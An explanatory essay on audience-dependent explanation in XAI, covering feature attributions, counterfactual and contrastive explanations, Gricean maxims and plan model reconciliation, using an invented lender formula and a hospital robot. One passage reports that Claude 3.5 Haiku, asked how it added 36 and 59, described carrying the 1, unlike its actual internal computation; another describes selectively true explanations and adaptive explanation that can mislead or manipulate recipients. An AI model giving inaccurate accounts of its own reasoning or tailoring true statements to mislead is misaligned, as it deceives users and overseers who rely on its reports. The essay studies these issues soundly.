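# Audience-dependent explanation in explainable AI research

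## What is explained, and what makes an explanation true to a model

Explainable AI (XAI) is the area of research that tries to give people understandable accounts of how AI systems reach their outputs. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the fairly recent name to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The concern is much older, since MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a large component for explaining its conclusions. Much of the field now holds that whether an explanation is good depends on its recipient, the person or body to whom someone gives it. The recipient may be an engineer, a doctor, a court or an affected person, meaning someone about whom an AI system makes or supports a decision, such as a loan applicant.

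### A model and a refusal

Most systems that XAI researchers study are built around a predictive model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case and returns an estimate, a label or a score. Developers usually choose the function's general form, and a learning procedure then adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs match past cases as closely as possible. Martens and colleagues point out that the wider AI system may combine several models and add business rules that turn a prediction into an action. For example, a bank's model might estimate the risk of default, while a separate rule sets how much risk the bank will accept.

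An invented lender shows the parts. Its model computes a score

s = 2I − 3D − 4M + Y

where I is the applicant's income and D the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands of euros, M is the number of missed payments in the past year, and Y is the number of years at the current address. The lender approves the loan if s ≥ 0. One applicant has an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 20,000, missed one payment, and has lived at the same address for a year. So I = 3, D = 2, M = 1 and Y = 1, the score is 6 − 6 − 4 + 1 = −3, and the lender refuses.

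Income, debt and missed payments are obviously relevant to whether someone will repay. Years at an address (Y) needs more scrutiny because it can stand in for being a recent migrant, even if the lender never asks about migration. Nobody can have lived at an address for longer than they have lived in the country, so everyone who arrived last year has a low Y. The proxy is imperfect, since people born in the country who moved recently also have a low Y.

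Real lending data contain variables of this kind. The German credit records supplied by Hofmann (2014), long used in machine learning research, have one column for years at the present residence and another for whether the borrower is a foreign worker. A corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), dates the records to the 1970s. The evidence is better for a related variable, the length of a person's credit history. The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that recent immigrants had somewhat lower credit scores than their repayment warranted, apparently because their short American credit histories made them resemble young borrowers. The report found no sign that the inputs to its model stood in for race or ethnicity, so the parallel has limits. More recently, *Immigration and Credit in America*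 (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) found that immigrants' average score at age thirty was 20 points above that of non-immigrants, yet immigrants still had lower average credit card limits for a decade after arriving.

The applicant can see why the invented lender refused without special tools, because the formula has four terms that can be checked by hand. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Most models of current interest are far too big for that. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, attribute the difficulty to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the non-linear way they interact, so that the effect of one input can depend on the values of all the others. *Managing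 explanations* cites an estimate that people can follow about seven rules at once. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a company could publish every parameter of such a model without helping its customers understand it.

The need for an explanation also varies with the person asking. Someone who builds a system wants to know whether it works as intended. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives examples of what a person affected by a decision may ask instead, such as whether the treatment was fair or what would bring a better result next time. These questions are not quite the same as asking why the applicant is a bad risk. Martens and colleagues insist on this difference, treating why the system denied someone credit as a question about a model and why that person is not creditworthy as a question about the world. The invented formula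 subtracts four points for a missed payment, which explains the refusal whether or not missed payments have anything to do with later default.

### Ways of explaining an output

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers a single decision and global if it covers the whole model. The lender's formula is a complete global description, and an account of why this applicant got −3 is a local explanation. The two can emphasize quite different factors. Missed payments carry the most weight in the formula, but they contribute nothing to the score of an applicant who has missed none, so a local explanation could leave them out. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect developers, validators and regulators to care more about global explanations and individual customers to care more about local ones.

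When a model is too complex to serve as its own explanation, the usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces once the model is finished. Many of these procedures need only feed the model inputs and record its outputs. The recipient then learns about the model indirectly, through a procedure that has errors of its own.

A large family of post hoc methods yields feature attributions. A feature is one of the model's inputs, and a feature attribution is a list of how much each input pushed the output up or down, measured from a reference case. In the additive version, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines, the contributions must account exactly for the difference between the two outputs:

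f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case being explained, φ₀ is the output for the reference case, and each remaining φ is one input's contribution. If the reference is an applicant with zero for everything, whose score is 0, the refused applicant's income contributes +6, the debt −6, the missed payment −4 and the year at the address +1, which sum to −3. Another reference case, such as the average applicant, would give different figures for the same refusal.

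Two methods, LIME and SHAP, dominate practice. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, adds the inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change it makes to the prediction, averaged over every possible order.

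The averaging in SHAP comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a joint payoff among players. It matters when inputs interact in the model or are correlated in the data, as income and debt may be, because an input's effect can then depend on whether it is added early or late. If the formula is linear, like the lender's, and the inputs are independent, the order makes no difference, and each input's contribution is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. For large models there are too many orders to try, so programs estimate the result from samples. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same case, differing only in their random starting point, can list different inputs as important. LIME has a comparable weakness. Its inventors acknowledge that no simple weighted formula will fit the model well if it curves sharply even near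 the case being explained. A good fit still holds only near that case. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers at everyday scales but misleads anyone who applies it beyond them.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output, without listing the inputs' contributions. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Their definition requires every other variable to stay the same. A counterfactual explanation suits someone who wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it, and it does not describe the model's internal workings.

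Several counterfactuals usually hold at once. The invented applicant would have got the loan with no missed payment (s = 1), with debts of 10,000 euros (s = 0), with an income of 45,000 (s = 0) or after four years at the same address (s = 0). Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change ideal, but they concede that there is no agreed way to compare the sizes of different kinds of change, such as a change in debt and a change in address. They also note that several counterfactuals, chosen according to what the recipient can change, may be more helpful than one. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, although it will no longer count within a year.

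### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what the recipient already believes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

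The wording of the second definition varies. For Jacovi and Goldberg, plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, write about alignment with prior knowledge. If a model detects a dog in a photograph, an aligned explanation highlights the dog rather than the background. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) ties plausibility to the user's idea of how the model works. Under any of these definitions, an explanation can have either property without the other.

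Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the AI company examined the internal computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's earlier language models, uses to add 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while another determines its last digit exactly; together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible because most readers learned to add that way, but it is unfaithful because it does not match the computation the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The researchers add that their method captures only a fraction of the computation,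 so even their account is only partly faithful.

An explanation that clashes with common knowledge may be the one a user needs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to label animals on snow as wolves. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and 10 of the 27 trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw LIME explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, but a second look is unlikely to account for a shift of that size.

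The snow explanation does not fit what anyone knows about wolves, but it fits very well what 12 of the students already suspected about the classifier. An explanation's plausibility therefore depends on who receives it and which of their beliefs it is compared with, even though its faithfulness stays the same.

Researchers can find out whether an explanation is plausible by asking people, but they can't test its faithfulness that way. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness against the model itself. A common test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output changes. When the explanation is itself a small model, as in LIME, another test counts how often its outputs agree with the original model's on similar cases. Ribeiro and colleagues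 also tried LIME on classifiers simple enough for them to know which features mattered, at most ten for any case. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

Large models have no such answer key. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of an accepted measure of correctness among the main limitations of current techniques. The problem remains open, and a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), examines whether existing tests of faithfulness for written-out reasoning are reliable. An explanation that simplifies a complex model must leave something out, so it can't be expected to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness and to say for which models and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

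### One refusal, several true accounts

The invented lender makes a useful test case because we can check any explanation of its decisions against its formula. If the lender blamed the refusal on unstable employment, many applicants would believe it, but the explanation would be false because the formula has no term for employment. Many would find it bizarre to be told that three more years at their address would have brought approval, even though that is correct.

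Suppose the lender tells different people different things, all of them true. It tells the applicant that the loan would have been approved without the missed payment. It gives the loan officer the full breakdown from the zero reference case, in which debt took away more points than the missed payment did. It tells a regulator looking into discrimination that an applicant with the same finances and four years at one address would have been approved, which means the rule can reject a recent migrant where it would accept a settled resident. All three accounts follow from the formula, but an applicant who hears only about the missed payment has no reason to wonder about the address.

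Tailoring means changing the content, detail or form of an explanation to suit its recipient. It is useful because few applicants want the breakdown, while a regulator needs more than the missed payment. It can also be abused, as when Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected woman what income, job tenure and loan amount would have won approval, but deliberately doesn't tell her that being a man would have won it too. The researcher Bernease Herman calls an explanation persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit or convince its recipient. This bank's explanation seems to give up none, since what the bank told her was correct. The applicant, the loan officer and the regulator may each be told something different but true about the same refusal, and it is hard to say when this selection stops informing the recipient and starts to mislead.

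## Explanations as answers to "why this rather than that?"

The applicant, the loan officer and the regulator can each get a different explanation of the same refusal because they are asking slightly different questions. Much of the XAI work on this point goes back to Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller complained that XAI researchers mostly relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is, even though the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

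Miller drew four findings from this literature. First, people want to know why P happened rather than Q. Second, they are content with one or two causes, which they select with some bias. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people cite the faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there at every launch. Third, probabilities alone rarely satisfy them. If the lender told the applicant only that it refuses most people who have missed a payment, the applicant would learn of a pattern but not the reason for it. Fourth, explanation is social, because the explainer fits it to what the recipient seems to believe.

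The finding about alternatives matters most, because the alternative someone has in mind largely determines which causes are worth selecting. In the question "Why P rather than Q?", philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants who had to explain why certain robots belonged to a category picked out the features that distinguished it from other categories. Participants who only had to describe the robots mentioned many more features.

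### The Difference Condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton begins *Making a Difference* with a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both causes are real, but the peasant is comparing this year with other years, when the rains came, and the official is comparing India with other countries.

Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q failed to happen. In Lipton's example, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, but only if Jones never had syphilis. The reasoning resembles a controlled experiment, in which the researcher looks for the one difference between two otherwise similar cases.

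David Lewis had earlier proposed a looser requirement, that the explanation cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Smith's syphilis meets this requirement even if Jones had syphilis too, since one man's infection would not have caused the other man's paresis. But in that case, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why only he developed paresis. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two histories.

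The invented lender's formula, s = 2I − 3D − 4M + Y, illustrates the condition. The refused applicant has I = 3, D = 2, M = 1 and Y = 1, and scores −3. Suppose a neighbor with the same figures except for M = 0 scored 1 and got the loan. Income, debt and address are the same for both, so the missed payment is the only possible answer to "why me and not my neighbor?" Now suppose the applicant is compared with a colleague who differs only in having D = 1, and who scored exactly 0. The answer is now the debt, because the colleague also missed a payment. The missed payment still lowers the refused applicant's score by four points, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

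Miller later restated the condition in terms of structural causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of others. The lender's system is one, since the four inputs fix the score and the score fixes the decision. Miller built on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause. Under that definition, the cause and its effect must both have actually occurred, the effect must fail to occur under some other values of the same variables, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Miller's contrastive version replaces the single cause with a pair, made up of the values that helped bring about P and different values of the same variables that help bring about Q. A variable with the same value in both halves can't appear. The answer about the neighbor is then the pair (M = 1, M = 0), and the answer about the colleague is (D = 2,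 D = 1).

Miller also distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "why P but Q?", where Q happened in another case. Asking why the lender didn't approve the loan is the first kind of question, and the applicant's question about the neighbor is the second.

The reference case of a feature attribution works much like a foil. The refused applicant's attribution is −4 for the missed payment and zero for everything else when the reference case is the neighbor, but −3 for the debt and zero for everything else when it is the colleague. Anyone who computes an attribution has therefore chosen a comparison, even if the recipient never learns what it was.

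Real pairs of applicants seldom differ in only one respect, and Lipton concedes that the condition doesn't settle what to say when they differ in several. An applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and debts of 15,000, but otherwise the same record as the refused applicant, would score 0.5 and get the loan, though neither difference would have been enough alone. Differences can also have opposite effects on the score. An applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 20,000, no missed payment and less than a year at the address (Y = 0) would score 2, even though the refused applicant did better on the address.

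### Why the answer can be short

A contrastive answer needs less information than a full list of causes because it can leave out the causes that the fact and the foil share. The explainer does not even need to know what those causes are. If two applicants differ in only one input, that input accounts for the whole difference between their scores, however complicated the model is.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured the saving for software agents that developers program in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. In the running example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

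- the goal of getting kitchen coffee
- having a card of its own
- a staff card being available
- a colleague with a coffee machine being out of the office
- a preference for its own card over someone else's
- a preference for kitchen coffee over coffee from a shop

If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts of the explanation remain: it had a card, and it preferred to use its own. Winikoff generated 1,000 random programs of this kind and compared their full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing.

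### Finding the foil

Each of the four single changes that would have won the refused applicant the loan supplies a foil. They follow from changing one input at a time until the score reaches zero:

2I − 6 − 4 + 1 ≥ 0, so I ≥ 4.5

6 − 3D − 4 + 1 ≥ 0, so D ≤ 1

6 − 6 − 4M + 1 ≥ 0, so M ≤ ¼, which in whole payments means M = 0

6 − 6 − 4 + Y ≥ 0, so Y ≥ 4

Each result describes an approved person someone might compare with the applicant. The question "Why did the lender refuse rather than approve?" does not specify which of these people to use, so a recipient who wants one answer needs a more specific foil.

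The applicant may well compare the decision with last year. With the same income and debts, no missed payment and a new address, the score was 6 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 0, and the lender would have approved the loan. The missed payment explains the change, since the extra year at the address helped. A loan officer may instead compare the applicant with the colleague, who had the same income and the same late payment but got a different decision, and then the answer is the debt. The regulator's foil is the settled resident with Y = 4, so the answer is the address. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) builds such comparisons into explanations of a loan denial, comparing the applicant with another person, the applicant's own past, or a hypothetical outcome.

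People often leave the foil unstated. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but it is useless to someone who wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

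Human listeners are good at guessing the foil from words and tone, but a program needs another method. It could treat "not P" as the foil, but Miller, following Lipton, notes that this amounts to asking for all the causes again. It could also ask the recipient. Where that isn't practical, Miller suggests looking for what was abnormal about the event, or even using the recipient's gaze and gestures. Winikoff's software collects every alternative that was open to the agent at that point and includes any factor that matters for at least one of them, which makes the answer longer.

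Many machine learning methods take the foil from the model instead, usually the nearest outcome that differs from the actual one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) object in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that the nearest alternative for the model may not be the one a person expected. For our applicant, the nearest approved case might differ in debt, while the applicant is thinking about the missed payment. Whoever chooses the foil can also choose one that serves their own interests, such as a comparison that leaves out the address.

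### Does every explanation need a foil?

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted that contrast is fundamental to explanation. On Ruben's early account, explaining why P happened rather than Q means first giving an ordinary explanation of P, then explaining how P kept Q from happening. Some questions also seem to have no foil. Someone who sees copper burn with a green flame may want to know why it is green without having expected red. Miller reports a similar view from Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who think people ask such plain questions out of curiosity and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them.

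Lipton's paresis case is hard to reconcile with Ruben's early account, because Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. A contrast can also be easier to explain than the fact. A taste for modern plays explains why someone saw a new play rather than a classic, but not why that person went out at all. These examples suggest treating contrastive explanations as parts of a fuller explanation. The full explanation of the refusal consists of the lender's formula, its cutoff and the applicant's four figures, and each foil picks out part of it. If so, Miller overstates when he says that people request only contrastive explanations, but an explainer should still find out whether the recipient has an alternative in mind before deciding what to leave out.

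The regulator poses a more serious difficulty. Comparing one recent migrant with one settled resident proves that the address can decide a case, but not how often it does. An applicant's finances contribute 2I − 3D − 4M to the score. A newcomer with Y = 0 and a resident with Y = 4 who have the same finances get different decisions exactly when that subtotal is at least −4 but below 0. To judge the rule, the regulator needs to know how many applicants fall in that range and who they are. It would also help to know that the formula treats one more year at an address as equal to 5,000 euros of extra income, which no single comparison would reveal.

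Miller does not claim to meet this need. The review concentrates on what Miller calls everyday explanation, or why a particular thing happened, on the grounds that users lose trust when they can't make sense of decisions they have observed. Contrastive questions can also be about a whole system, such as why the lender counts years at an address rather than ignoring them. The answer would have to come from the past cases and the developers' choices. So the difficulty lies with explanations of single cases, contrastive or not, and a regulator who received only those would need a great many.

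### Experiments with matched foils

If Miller is right, people should do better with an explanation whose foil matches what they expected. But much of the evidence is about what people like, rather than how well they do. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system were mostly positive about contrastive explanations, and one found that seeing the alternatives made it easier to accept a proposed maneuver. This is encouraging for designers, but supervisors can also willingly accept a bad maneuver, so these responses don't show that the explanations improved their decisions.

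Winikoff tested the idea on 104 people, divided into groups that saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Trust was roughly half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. When participants later saw both types side by side, they preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

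Winikoff suspects that some of the foils were wrong. In one scenario the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it. That comparison left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, which is what a person would want to hear if they were asking why the robot flipped it then. This guess is plausible, but it was made after the results were in. The results are also harder to interpret because, in two of the six scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read full explanations. Since the systems in the study deserved trust, the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would help anyone catch a mistake.

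Buçinca and colleagues ran a more direct test, with 628 participants in the final analysis. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, fairly inactive, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation covers how pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. According to the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

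The researchers predicted that foil with a simple model trained on choices that other laypeople had made without help. They compared predicted foils with foils drawn at random from the list, and with participants' own answers, given before they saw the explanation. Everyone did five tasks without AI, then fourteen with whatever help their group received, then five more without AI. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and it was right about 71% of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did at the start, and the share of wrong AI suggestions that people followed.

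| Group | Correct afterwards, without AI | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations, and the two groups were about equally accurate while the AI was helping (56% and 58%). This is good evidence for contrastive explanations of this design, at least over a single session with online workers. The evidence that predicting the foil matters is weaker, because the gap of six percentage points between predicted and random foils was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a sensible choice for the person described, which would have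 narrowed the gap.

Explanations that used a participant's own answer as the foil did no better than those that used a predicted one, even though a person's own answer ought to be the perfect foil. This may be partly because participants who agreed with the AI got a one-sided explanation, so the own-answer group saw fewer contrasts. That group also felt less competent and less free in their choices than the group with predicted foils. Overall, how competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

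None of the contrastive designs made people better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI help chose correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same questions. The design of the errors probably contributed, because the simulated AI's wrong recommendation was always the mistake laypeople were most likely to make. The predicted foil was an even less suitable exercise, so the explanation made a poor choice look good by comparison. Earlier studies had found that people who commit to an answer first are less likely to follow wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues saw no such benefit when the explanation then gave reasons against the participant's own answer, and they suspect that this directness made it more persuasive.

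## Explanation as a conversation fitted to what the recipient believes

Guessing someone's foil means guessing what that person expected, but an explainer usually needs to know more about their beliefs than that. One applicant may remember the missed payment but not know that the lender counts it, while another may have forgotten the payment. The two need different answers even if both ask why they didn't get the loan. On the social account of explanation, which Miller's review recommended to XAI researchers, explaining passes knowledge from one party to another. What the explainer says depends on what the explainer thinks the recipient believes, and the explainer can be wrong about that.

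### What a cooperative speaker leaves out

The psychologist Denis Hilton distinguished finding out why something happened from explaining it to someone. An investigation may find dozens of causes, but an explanation only has to fill a gap in one person's knowledge. In *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, Hilton (1991) argues that explanations follow the rules of ordinary cooperative conversation, so they should be informative, relevant, clear and probably true.

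The rules come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who grouped them under four maxims:

- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Under Grice's maxim of quality, the hypothetical lender should not blame unstable employment, because its formula ignores employment stability. The maxim of quantity means the loan officer should not tell applicants their own income. To follow the maxim of relation, the answer should address the applicant's foil, which is the alternative outcome they have in mind. Under the maxim of manner, "you missed a payment" is better than "M = 1 contributed −4".

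Under Grice's maxims, speakers may leave things out mainly because they should say no more than the listener needs (quantity), and partly because they should stay relevant (relation). Omission doesn't violate the maxim of quality, which applies only to what speakers assert. But the maxim of quantity also requires them to say as much as the listener needs, so they can violate it by saying too little, even if everything they say is true.

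Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people explain in this way in *Attribution in conversational context* (1993). Participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a researcher posing as someone who knew about George's character, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to pick an unusual factor that they thought the listener didn't know about, so their explanations of the same fight varied with the listener. In a second experiment, people who pay close attention to the impression they make were no more likely than others to do this, and possibly less likely. This tailoring therefore looks more like a habit of conversation than a way of managing appearances.

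Saying too much can also mislead people. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both cases, apparently because participants assumed that everything they were told mattered. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when participants learned that the facts were chosen at random. A lender that lists every variable could therefore make the decisive one seem less important than it was.

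Listeners who assume that a speaker tells them what is relevant may also assume that anything left out is irrelevant. How readily they accept what a speaker implies depends on who is speaking. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw gave people accounts of a car accident that presupposed certain false details. People later recalled those details as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from one of the drivers. An applicant who sees the bank's software as a neutral bystander will probably infer more from what it leaves out than one who sees it as the bank's representative.

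The recipient's beliefs can determine whether a sentence is an explanation. In an example from Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar, "the water is hot because the central heating is on" explains the hot water to someone who has felt it, but serves as an argument that the water must be hot for someone who doubts it. More recently, Gerstenberg and Icard built a formal theory of causal explanation on conversational principles like Grice's. They find that familiar virtues of explanations follow from the theory, as do some subtle effects of social norms on which causes people cite.

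### Explaining over several turns

Grice's maxims concern what the speaker should say, but Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues, in *Explanation as a social practice*, also give the recipient an active role. They propose that the explainer and the recipient construct an understanding together, turn by turn, within social roles that shape what each expects of the other. They criticize XAI for treating the recipient as passive, taking a narrow view of the social process, and assessing understanding too crudely.

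The applicant might first ask why the lender refused the loan, and learn about the missed payment. "But my colleague missed one too," the applicant replies. This gives the lender a foil it could hardly have guessed, and changes the right answer from the missed payment to the debt. The loan officer could then ask what would happen if the applicant paid off 10,000 euros. An applicant who correctly says that the lender would approve the loan has shown more understanding than one who can only repeat the explanation.

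Unlike a one-shot explainer, a program that explains like this has to divide its explanation into pieces, keep a record of what the recipient seems to have understood (a partner model), and revise both after each reply. In the chapter *Adaptation*, Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026) describe two processes behind such adjustment, monitoring (keeping track of understanding) and scaffolding (giving support that fits it). Both are well established in research on human tutoring, so their use in XAI is partly an extrapolation. The chapter is in *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026), which also covers gaze, gesture and other signals a system might use to follow how an explanation is going.

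Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, trace the idea of programs that model their users back to at least 1970, and find it remarkable that most proposed XAI systems still give everybody the same generic explanation. They also report that, in experiments with a simulated diagnostic system, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. If a system explains at every step, most of its explanations may therefore do no good.

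The final chapter of *Social explainable AI* discusses whether adaptive explanation makes manipulation and deception easier. The worry is reasonable, because a record of what someone misunderstands can be used to correct the misunderstanding or to exploit it. This choice is especially clear in AI planning research, where systems represent the recipient's beliefs explicitly and compute which ones to correct.

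### Model reconciliation

A planner is a program that looks for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, complained that explanations of plans had relied only on the planner's own model, which they called a "soliloquy". Such explanations might satisfy an engineer debugging the planner, but they are little use to someone who understands the situation differently.

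Their alternative uses two models. Call the robot's own model R. It contains the facts, goals, possible actions and costs that the robot plans with. Call the human's idea of that model H. If a plan is the cheapest in R but not in H, the human will find it odd. An explanation is a set E of corrections to H, all of them taken from R, and it is complete if the plan is now the cheapest in the corrected model:

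C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Here π is the plan, C(π, H + E) is its cost in the corrected model, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A minimal explanation is the smallest complete E.

Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples to a laboratory by one of three routes, and its supervisor has an outdated idea of the building.

| Route | Robot's model (R) | Supervisor's idea of it (H) |
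|---|---|---|
| Bridge | closed | open, 4 minutes |
| Courtyard | open, 7 minutes | open, 7 minutes |
| Basement | open, 9 minutes | locked; would take 5 minutes if open |

The robot goes through the courtyard, but the supervisor expected it to take the bridge, which would have been three minutes faster. Three things are true in the robot's model (R) but not in the supervisor's (H): the bridge is closed, the basement door is open, and a slow elevator adds four minutes to the basement route.

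The search for a minimal explanation starts from H and tries the corrections one at a time. Telling the supervisor about the door or the elevator would not help, because the bridge would still seem to take 4 minutes. Telling the supervisor about the bridge would rule out that route, and because the supervisor believes the basement is locked, the courtyard would become the best choice. The search stops with E = {bridge}, and the robot reports that the bridge is closed.

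Simpler methods do worse. If the robot reported every difference between the models, the explanation would be complete but could be very long in a real building. If it reported only the differences that concern the route it took, it would report nothing, because the two models agree about the courtyard.

The implicit foil in this framework is every other plan the human could think of. If the supervisor asks about one particular route, the explanation only has to show that the courtyard is at least as good as that route. A correction may also have to remove a belief. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) defines the explanation for someone with a false belief as the smallest pair consisting of a belief to add and a belief to drop.

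A robot can sometimes avoid explaining itself by doing what people expect, but its plans are then less efficient. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) compared plans for a simulated search-and-rescue robot in an empirical study with the same title as the 2017 paper. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 corrections each. Plans that fully matched the human's expectations needed no corrections, but their average cost was 16.

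The same study also tested whether people explain this way. Participants saw a robot's route on an accurate map and had to justify it to a teammate with a faulty map by marking corrections. The 12 who received no further instructions mostly marked every difference, while another 10, asked to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimal explanations. People can evidently find minimal explanations but don't necessarily choose them unless asked to be brief. Many participants also added notes, some comparing the costs of alternative routes.

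In a second experiment, 27 people judged the robot's routes and could ask for corrections to their map. They usually reached the right verdict, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Whenever the robot gave a complete explanation, the right verdict was that its plan was the best available, so anyone who simply trusted the robot would have scored well. A few maps were more informative because some participants got an incomplete explanation, which showed only that the route was possible. Participants generally noticed the difference.

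### Explanations that further facts can overturn

The hospital supervisor now knows that the bridge is closed. Suppose a cleaner then mentions that the basement door is open. The supervisor still doesn't know about the elevator, so the basement route seems to take 5 minutes and the robot's 7-minute route looks like a mistake again. The explanation no longer works, even though everything the supervisor has heard is true.

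A monotonic explanation rules this out because the plan must be optimal in H + E and remain optimal whatever further corrections from R the human receives. {bridge} fails because of the door, but {bridge, elevator} meets the requirement, since a supervisor who then hears about the door will estimate 9 minutes for the basement. The algorithm for finding such explanations works backward from R and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave uncorrected, which here contains only the door.

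The monotonic explanation may at first leave the supervisor wondering why the robot mentions the elevator on a route that is locked anyway. By Grice's standards, the robot seems to be saying more than it needs to, and the remark makes sense only to someone who knows about the door.

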